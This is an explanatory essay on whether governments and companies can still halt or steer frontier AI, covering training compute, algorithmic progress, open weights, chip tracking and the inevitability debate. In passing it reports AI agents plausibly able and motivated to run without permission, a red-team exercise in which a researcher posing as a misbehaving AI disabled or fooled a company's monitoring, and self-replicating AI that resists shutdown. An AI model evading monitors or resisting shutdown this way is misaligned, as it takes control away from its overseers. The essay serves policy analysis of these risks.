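# Whether Humanity Can Still Steer Advanced AI Once It Cannot Be Undone

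## How advanced AI is made and who could hold it back

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. As of late 2026, a few companies build it, nearly all in the United States and China. The best known are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their products hold conversations, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. People have argued for years about whether anyone can still control where this leads. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that some of the industry's leaders began calling for a slowdown in September 2026.

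Companies can reverse only some of what they have done. Nobody can collect every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company can still cancel a data center it hasn't started building. Whether the downloaded copies leave no choice but to join in or be left behind, as many people conclude, depends on how companies make these models and who supplies what they need.

### From text to weights

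A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The finished model consists of these weights, stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy like any other file.

Training begins with random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each token, the computers compare the model's prediction with what came next, then nudge the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The average error is the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well the model compresses the information in text. A cluster of tens of thousands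 of specialized chips or more works on a single model for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the scientific review summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. *How language models are trained* (University of New Mexico, 2026) demonstrates this by giving two versions of one small model the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work. The version with further training replies, while the version that was only pretrained continues the text, because nothing in its training marked the message as part of a conversation.

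Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favor whatever earned better grades. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants this way, and the gains in capability can be large. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a common capability scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

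Since then, progress in pretraining has picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI-testing nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text, so the exact ratio may not hold up. Still, anyone who wants to slow development has to watch at least two stages.

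### Why running a model is cheap

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that running a model takes about two operations per weight for every token. Training takes about six, because the computers must also work out how to change each weight. Pretraining a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as using it to write about thirty billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

The hardware differs just as much. One working copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and run the calculations at a tolerable speed. For a small model that can be a single graphics card, and for a large one a server or a few. Models use more computing power when they get extra "thinking time" before they answer, which NVIDIA's *What Is AI Training?* lists as a third way to improve results. Companies run many copies side by side on enormous fleets of chips to serve their customers,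 but someone who wants the model's abilities for one purpose needs only one copy. Because one copy needs so much less hardware than training does, a company that finishes a training run can use the same cluster to run a vast number of copies of the new model.

Who can hold back a model depends largely on who has its weights. With closed weights, the developer keeps them on machines it controls and sells access, and can later change the model or withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their best models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, so its developer cannot turn off other people's copies. Examples include Meta's Llama models and many of those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

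### Cheaper training, and AI that does the research

Training itself gets cheaper too. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that lower the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed by combining many tests into one capability score and relating the score to compute:

C = k · log F + b

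Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is a constant for how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimated value of k is 0.168, and b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take under 2 × 10²⁵ in one year and about 3 × 10²⁴ in two. The estimate is very uncertain, since k comes from just three families of Llama models and the plausible range for the yearly reduction runs from none to a factor of fifty.

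Some evidence also suggests that better methods help developers with the most computing power most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for tiny models, at around 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress may have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000. If that pattern carries over to current models, someone with a small cluster gains less from each new method than someone with a large one.

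In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test their successors. An Anthropic text from June 2026, reposted by 53AI, divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). AI has advanced much further in the engineering than in the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that such work by AI is probably already speeding up progress at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

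The strongest models of autumn 2026 are very good at work that a computer can check, and weaker at work that requires judgment. METR times people on a large set of tasks and then tests which tasks the models can complete, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). However, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds that real research is messier than any benchmark, and that at an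 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own. But the best models are not public. Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, the newest of them well ahead of anything it sells, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

### Who has a hand on development

A frontier model needs chips, electricity, money, skilled people, legal permission and customers. Different parties supply these, and each could hold something back.

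| Party | What it could withhold |
|---|---|
| Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the US, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China | A training run, a release, the weights, the use of a new model in their own research |
| Chip supply chain, including NVIDIA (design), TSMC in Taiwan (manufacture) and ASML in the Netherlands (chipmaking machines) | New chips, the machines that make them, maintenance |
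| Governments | Export licenses, building permits, public contracts, legal permission to train or sell |
| Investors | Capital for the next cluster |
| Researchers and engineers | Their labor, and the publication of their methods |
| Users | Payment, data and, as voters, political support |

The companies that develop advanced AI have the most direct control over it, and in the spring of 2026 they could still stop their own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the leading US companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running without permission, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down. METR expected this margin to shrink within months. Restraint by one company also has a limited effect on the field. Ho and colleagues estimate that several leading developers were probably only a few months apart in 2025, so if one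 stops and the others carry on, another will reach the same capabilities a little later.

Chips look like the best place to apply pressure because few firms can make advanced ones, but this control weakens as capable models need less compute. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic said "most" models, so the largest may have used more. That seems right, and it suggests that chip controls restrain developers of the next frontier model more than those content to stay a step or two behind.

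Governments can put pressure on every other party in the table, but they are slow. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can change beyond recognition. A rule can also fail to cover the models it is meant for. Anthropic once backed 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation but now recommends a tenth of that, because the higher figure would exempt some capable models.

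At present, investors mostly push companies to move faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and expects the worst from it unless regulation changes what the market rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes researchers as having influence out of proportion to their numbers. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices decided their choice, and says those companies then take an interest in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled people are scarce and companies compete for them. Researchers' influence should weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

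### Four questions and three responses

Arguments about all this tend to slide between four questions:

1. Can anyone undo the AI that already exists?
2. Can anyone stop further development?
3. Can anyone direct it?
4. Who would do the directing?

Unwinding existing AI would mean returning to a state in which the technology, or a given level of it, is no longer available. The difficulty of doing this does not make further development inevitable, though the claim that people must join in or be left behind usually assumes that it does. People can tinker with a downloaded model and get more out of it, but a much stronger model takes new training, which needs chips, money, staff and permission that somebody could refuse. Perhaps nobody will refuse them, but the existence of old copies does not establish that, because it depends on what the people involved decide.

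Whether AI can be stopped is also a separate question from whether it can be directed. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", yet says that developers must steer and slow down. He considers a halt undesirable because of AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that safe AI is possible, but these reasons don't settle whether a halt is feasible. Karpf writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. He disagrees about who should be in charge, given that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

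Companies, countries and individuals can respond to advanced AI by steering, abstaining or taking part. Steering means changing the speed, order, kind or distribution of AI development without ending it. For example, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. This was pacing, the form of steering that limits how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Abstaining means declining to build or use a technology, alone or with others. An engineer who turns down every offer from a frontier company abstains. Taking part means helping to build AI or to decide how others build it, and need not involve making models stronger. In 2026, for example, a METR researcher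 spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

The same company can build advanced AI, delay it, and abstain from using it. Anthropic builds frontier models, has delayed one, and has promised to keep each newly trained frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. This promise covers only one use for a short time, and Amodei recommends that the law require more than 60 days.

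## What could be undone and what could not

A change is irreversible for a given party, deadline and budget if that party could not restore the earlier state in that time and with that money. In an afternoon, OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. The US government could close every AI data center in the country within months, at enormous cost. Neither could retrieve every copy of a file that thousands of people around the world have saved.

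Hardly anything about AI is irreversible in the strict physical sense. Even the file could be recalled if somebody found and wiped every disk that might hold it, though no government has the reach or the public's permission to search like that. When people call a step irreversible, they nearly always mean that reversing it would be harder than anyone would accept, and the difficulty can change. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats irreversibility as something that disarming states can increase by degrees. They dismantle the materials, skills and institutions that keep a weapons program going, and each missing piece makes a return harder.

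Stopping further AI progress is much easier than removing the AI that already exists, because existing models can stay in use. But governments could lose the ability to stop even further progress.

### Fifteen ways to lose the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether the major governments could still restrict further frontier AI development enough if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. He assumes they would ban training runs above some amount of compute, gather AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor, and limit research that would make the ban useless. Existing models could keep running. He lists fifteen developments that would undermine such a plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

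| Development | How it weakens restraint | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Smugglers, armies or uncooperative states hold enough for a large training run | Difficult |
| Governments lose track of new chips | More factories, or simpler ways to make chips, multiply the places to watch | Difficult |
| Operators fool the monitoring of chips | Forbidden training passes for permitted work | Reversible |
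| Distributed training improves | Many small clusters do the work of one large one | Difficult |
| Algorithmic progress continues | Dangerous models need less and less training compute | Almost impossible |
| New methods, or longer "thinking" by models, replace big training runs | A cap on training compute misses the danger | Almost impossible |
| Limits on research fail | Researchers move abroad or join secret state programs | Difficult |
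| A developer trains a dangerous model | Nobody can confirm its deletion | Almost impossible |
| The weights of a dangerous model get out | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| An AI that can run and copy itself gets out | It finds new computers and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | A halt costs more, and voters may oppose it | Difficult |
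| AI companies gain influence | They lobby and campaign against limits | Reversible |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals can't trust each other to stop | Reversible |
| Nobody punishes violations | Cheating looks safe | Reversible |
| World politics changes | More countries must agree, or the US and China are at war | Difficult |

In total, five developments are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause harm on a huge scale, if it could do much to help build such a model, or if somebody could modify it to do either. This broad definition covers a model that is harmless in itself but good enough at AI research to design a dangerous successor.

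One development can also lead to another. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, so a reversible failure can have an irreversible result. A state that refuses inspections can accept them two years later, but a model trained in those two years will still exist.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which favors a halt, and the plan he tests comes from earlier work there. Someone who wants a halt has a reason to conclude that one is still possible but soon won't be, since a halt would be pointless if it were too late and not urgent if there were plenty of time. His ratings may still be right, but they are his own judgments and are worth checking.

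Barnett's ratings of reversibility don't all measure the same thing. Distributed training and algorithmic progress both consist of methods, which nobody can withdraw once they are published, yet Barnett rates the first as difficult to reverse and the second as almost impossible. The reason seems to be that governments could respond to distributed training, for example by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. But they could also respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the compute limit, until a dangerous model needs so little compute that no limit can catch it. The two ratings therefore compare how long the remedies would last.

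The ratings also depend on how much certainty governments want. Barnett has in mind rival states that must each be sure the other has stopped. He acknowledges that his measures are less useful to a government that will accept much less certainty. A country that only wants its own companies to go more slowly could tolerate several of the failures in the table.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

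Training a dangerous model gets its rating because, although a company can delete a model it regrets, no one else can be sure it did. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Training also produces many copies, because the developer spreads the model over many chips and regularly saves checkpoints in case something breaks. Even with tamper-proof records of all this, someone could extract weights by measuring signals that a chip gives off as it runs. The developer is best placed to do this because it has the machines.

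Inspectors who search for copies of a deleted model and find none have learned very little about whether any remain. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the company was honest, the model is gone, and in that sense the step was reversible. But a rival government still has to plan for the possibility that a copy survives, and might keep a copy of its own model for the same reason. After that, restraint means monitoring everything that could run the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

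Once a model's weights are public, everyone knows that copies exist. How far open-weight models trail closed ones therefore gives a rough idea of how long a company can still withdraw a new capability before an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated about three months.

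How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate for new kinds of work, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

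The lag of months between closed and open models depends on what companies choose to publish. If the developers of the best open models didn't release the next generation, the lag would grow, but they couldn't take back the models they have already released. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

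### What five years of progress would do to a training run

Methods are harder to take back than models, because they make new models cheap even if every old one disappears. Suppose that some capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that better methods divide this by g every year. After n years it takes

10²⁶ / gⁿ

operations. A modern AI accelerator, the kind of chip that fills these data centers, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training keeps it busy at perhaps 40% of that, so one chip gets through about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year.

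Nobody knows g very well. A 2024 estimate put it at about three, and a later one by Ho and colleagues put it at about six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true value is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on the averaging method. Compounded over five years, these differences become enormous.

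| Yearly gain | Operations needed after five years | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 250 chips for a year |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 33 chips for a year |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | One chip for a year |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | One chip for a month |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | One chip for five minutes |

The middle row is alarming because a capability that only a handful of companies can afford today would be within reach of anyone who can rent one chip for a year, and no inspector could find them all. But the last row is surely wrong, since nobody is going to train the equivalent of a frontier model in minutes. A sixtyfold gain therefore can't continue for five years, and perhaps the other rates can't either.

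The source of the savings is one reason for doubt. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including data written by stronger models. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. However, distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If nobody trained models beyond today's frontier, distillation could help others reach that frontier but would do much less to help them pass it. Some of the progress in the table would therefore stop if progress at the frontier stopped.

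Scale is another reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that found so little improvement for tiny models, attributes 88% of the gains it can explain at 2023 budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which today's models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more computation in a large run than in a small one. Together, the smaller improvements that the researchers tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

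If most methods work like this, the compute requirement calculated above falls more slowly each year, because each new method applies to a smaller run than the last one did and saves less there. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly gain falls from sixfold at 10²⁶ operations to twofold at 10²². After five years the capability would need about 9 × 10²² operations, or seven chips for a year instead of one. The requirement would still fall to a single chip about two years later, so the slowdown would be useful but would only delay that point.

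The evidence for this effect is thin. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated to budgets many thousands of times greater. They didn't test changes in data, and they left out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also suggest that developers well below the frontier benefit quite a lot. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December took about the same compute, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but the score rose from 142 to 146, with overlapping margins of error. In January 2026 another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, came within two points of GPT-5 on what may have been a tenth of the compute. But Epoch marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and Kimi's developer could have learned from stronger models.

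So the danger is real for anyone with a few hundred chips, but much less certain for someone with one. The calculation also ignores whether a single chip has enough memory to hold the model. Barnett's rating seems right for methods already published, but governments could still slow "continued" progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests one way to do so. If the most valuable methods help only in large runs, researchers need large runs to discover them, so a limit on compute would also slow the search for ways around it.

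### Whether people could forget how

All this assumes that knowledge can't be lost once it is public. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the bomb could in an important sense be uninvented. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so copy, from tacit knowledge, which they can't fully write down. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, for example, so if everyone who could ride died without teaching anyone, the next generation would have to work it out again.

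MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories and studied how the bomb had spread. The book version of their study is a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The Soviet Union had a diagram and a full description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its team needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British needed five years, even though some of their people had worked on the original and had written a manual from memory. Their explosive charges, which squeeze the core, kept shrinking unevenly in the molds, and the engineers ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape.

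Producing the plutonium took up part of that time, so the delays don't measure the lack of know-how alone. Iraq is a better test, because by the 1980s a country could buy much of the equipment. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and had ample computers and money, but it was short of experienced people and still had no workable design by 1991. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design, but an American official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

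MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, states would have to reinvent the bomb and not just copy it. They also acknowledged that everyone would still know a bomb is possible, so people trying to rebuild it would hesitate much less. Civilian nuclear power would keep some of the skills alive, and someone content with a crude device might need less skill than the big programs did. Even so, the loss of tacit knowledge would mean that rebuilding took years of effort by many people, which would give others time to notice.

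Some knowledge in AI is tacit in the same way. Training runs fail for reasons that no textbook lists. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that one older training method was nearly impossible to scale up beyond a certain setting, and that the field needed years to learn how best to scale transformers. Barnett thinks fairly few people can meaningfully advance the frontier even now. If the frontier teams broke up and nobody replaced them for forty years, their successors would probably have to relearn a lot.

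But the comparison with nuclear weapons fails for a trained model. MacKenzie defined explicit knowledge as what people can store and copy by impersonal means such as computer files, and regarded tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to intelligent machines. Modern AI got around that obstacle because models learn to write good prose or working code from examples, much as an apprentice would, without anyone writing down the rules. The skills are stored as weights in a file that anyone can copy perfectly, even though nobody can put those skills into words. The Soviets still had to build a bomb after they had the plans, whereas someone who downloads a model has a working system the same day.

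If a model can write training code, find out why a run failed and walk a beginner through the repair, its weights preserve knowledge of how to make AI that would otherwise be lost when the engineers died. Models can already do much of this, but judging which experiments are worth running is still mostly a human skill. So for now, AI could be partly uninvented if people stopped making it for a generation and kept no models that could teach them how. That becomes less likely as models get better at research, and if a model's weights are public, it will be very hard to ensure that nobody keeps a copy.

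Uninvention seems more plausible for chips. According to Barnett, making them is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A file of weights can't replace a factory, so if the few factories that make advanced chips closed and their staff retired, the machines that can run the old weights would slowly disappear.

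### Chips, habits and AI that runs itself

Chips are also the easiest item here to get rid of directly. They are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. A government can switch these off and let inspectors verify it. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and where chips go to hidden sites, the difficulty is mainly political.

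He worries more about the absolute number of missing chips, and the figures support his concern. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPU chips with as much computing power as two million of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, according to Epoch AI, twice as much as in the quarter before. If 1% of that quarter's shipments went missing, whoever had them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. Governments could keep track of 99% of the world's chips and still miss enough to train a frontier model by 2025 standards. This also makes it important to start tracking early, because a chip is much easier to find as it leaves the factory than after several resales.

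Those shipments are also a sign of economic dependence. Investors are paying for them because they expect AI to keep improving, and Barnett expects these investors to oppose any halt. He expects the companies to lobby against one too, and cites a February 2026 count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that one in four federal lobbyists in the US now works on AI. A hospital or software company that relies on today's models, however, loses nothing if nobody trains a stronger one, provided the present ones stay available. Dependence on existing AI is therefore more of a barrier to withdrawing it than to halting further development, though investors who have financed the next generation would lose money either way.

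The two kinds of dependence also grow differently. Money spent on data centers is lost only once, but the loss of skill gets worse with time. If programmers, and later accountants or radiologists, stopped practicing what a machine does for them, people would gradually lose the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about.

The weapons laboratories experienced this on a small scale. From 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, and designers relied more on computer programs. Some senior people left. Those who remained came to trust the calculations, and the younger ones trusted them most, as one veteran told MacKenzie. When testing resumed, a test showed that the programs had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons. The laboratories recovered because the break was short and many experienced people were still there. A society that wanted to give up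 AI after thirty years of using it would have fewer such people to ask. It could train new ones, so the change wouldn't be irreversible, but for some years neither the machines nor the people could do the work, and few governments would choose that unless they were very frightened.

The last item on the list, autonomous replication and adaptation, could be hard to undo. The term describes an AI that can obtain computing power, copy its own weights to new servers and cope with attempts to shut it down. Barnett allows that some such systems might spread widely and do little harm. For a dangerous one, he points to a report from the research institute RAND on last resorts such as shutting down the internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to knock out electronics. Even those might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses. They would also damage much besides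 the AI, which makes this the clearest case of a reversal that is physically possible but that hardly anyone would be willing to accept.

Such an AI would still need chips and electricity, which people could try to cut off. METR assessed that the leading companies could still shut down their own agents in the spring of 2026. This part of Barnett's list was therefore a forecast at that point, though the published methods, open weights and widely distributed chips on the list already existed.

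### No line to see in advance

Barnett doesn't expect the point of no return to be visible, because nobody can measure the things that would mark it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many. Developers can't tell exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then it already exists. There is also no reliable test of whether a model could drive AI research on its own far enough to produce something dangerous. Governments might learn that they had passed the point only by finding that they could no longer stop.

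He concludes that they should act early, with measures that demand little, such as tracking chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated. How much to give up to keep an option open is a separate question. His argument that the point of no return is invisible also counts against people who are sure it has already passed, because they have no better way of finding it than he does.

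## Whether further development is inevitable

Governments that could still stop frontier AI might never do it. Technological determinism is the view that human choices barely alter how technology develops. If that is right, a halt could delay stronger AI but not prevent it.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that makes training tasks for AI models and wants to automate the whole economy, hold something close to the strongest version of this view. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett at MIRI who listed fifteen ways to lose the ability to stop.) The essay ends with a job advertisement, and the idea that somebody else would do the work anyway is clearly useful to a company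 that is hiring. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### The argument, premise by premise

Barnett and colleagues think people discover the order in which inventions appear rather than choose it. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the necessary pieces exist, several people tend to find the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton regarded such coincidences as normal in science, and discoveries made only once as the exceptions that need explaining.

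Whole societies seem to converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilization had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency and kept standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They see the same pattern in AI. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

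Their next premise is that nobody controls the trajectory. Two obvious counterexamples are nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped building, and human cloning, which the world has not pursued. They answer that countries could do without nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams supply electricity at a similar price. Cloning, they argue, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

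They think the real test is whether people can restrain a technology that quickly gives its owner something nothing else can. Nuclear weapons did, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the early 19th century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years because the software was already spreading over the internet.

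They then argue that AI will replace workers and not just assist them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to almost any job, so they expect that companies that replace labor will outcompete companies that only support it, and that countries that refuse to automate will fall far behind. In their view, the only real choice left is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They also think hastening it would be good because of the medical cures and wealth it could bring. But those benefits don't bear on whether it is inevitable, since an inevitable future could also be terrible.

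The essay does less to explain why a society couldn't refuse a technology that most of its members dislike. In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, its rivals must adopt it too or lose resources to that group, even if nobody wants the result. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Dafoe gave farming as an example of a change that spread even though the typical person's health probably got worse. He cited the old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

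Historians who study a single invention closely find dead ends, rival designs and people arguing about what to build. Dafoe sees much steadier trends over centuries and across many competing societies. Both accounts can be correct at their own scale, so engineers' freedom in designing a product is weak evidence that their civilization could do without it.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more cautious idea, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve elsewhere, until even a tiny effort is enough. The falling cost of training AI is a good example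 of this.

Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence in a world that kept doing other science would be a counterexample of the second kind. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail is therefore circular, because the conjecture is true only if no such ban lasts.

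### Eventually, soon, and in this form

"Inevitable" can mean that somebody will eventually build AI able to do nearly all human work, that somebody will build it soon, or that it will take the form Mechanize expects, with autonomous agents replacing workers. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

| Premise | Eventually | Soon | In this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions follow once the necessary pieces exist | Supports it | Supports it if the pieces exist now | Supports it only if one design is clearly best |
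| The completion conjecture | Supports it while research continues | No support, since it sets no date | No support, since it concerns capabilities and not designs |
| Competition forces adoption | Supports it | Supports it if the advantage comes quickly | Supports it if replacing workers gives the larger advantage |
| Replacing labor is cheaper in the long run | Adds a motive | Little support | Supports it |

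A simple calculation shows how far apart "eventually" and "soon" can be. Suppose that a technology is under restraint and that each year there is a chance p that somebody builds it anyway. The chance that somebody has built it after n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the yearly chance that the technology is developed, is 1%, the cumulative chance is about 10% after ten years, 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. A determinist could therefore call the technology inevitable while a government correctly expected to prevent it for a generation. If the yearly chance instead halved every decade, perhaps because habits of restraint grew stronger, the chance that the technology is ever developed would be only about 18%.

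For AI, the yearly chance seems more likely to rise as training gets cheaper. That makes "eventually" a strong claim unless restraint also slows the research or tightens to match, but it is much weaker evidence about the next ten or twenty years. Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying such a technology may be possible, though they hold that forgoing it entirely is not. This concession matters more than they seem to think, because an extra twenty years might be enough time to learn how to make the technology safe, and different people might be in charge when it arrived.

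Their conclusion that we can only hasten advanced AI or wait for it therefore depends on more than its eventual development. Its timing and form must also be nearly fixed, or there would be other things to choose. The conclusion also assumes that one builder's absence would change nothing.

### How much of the order people can choose

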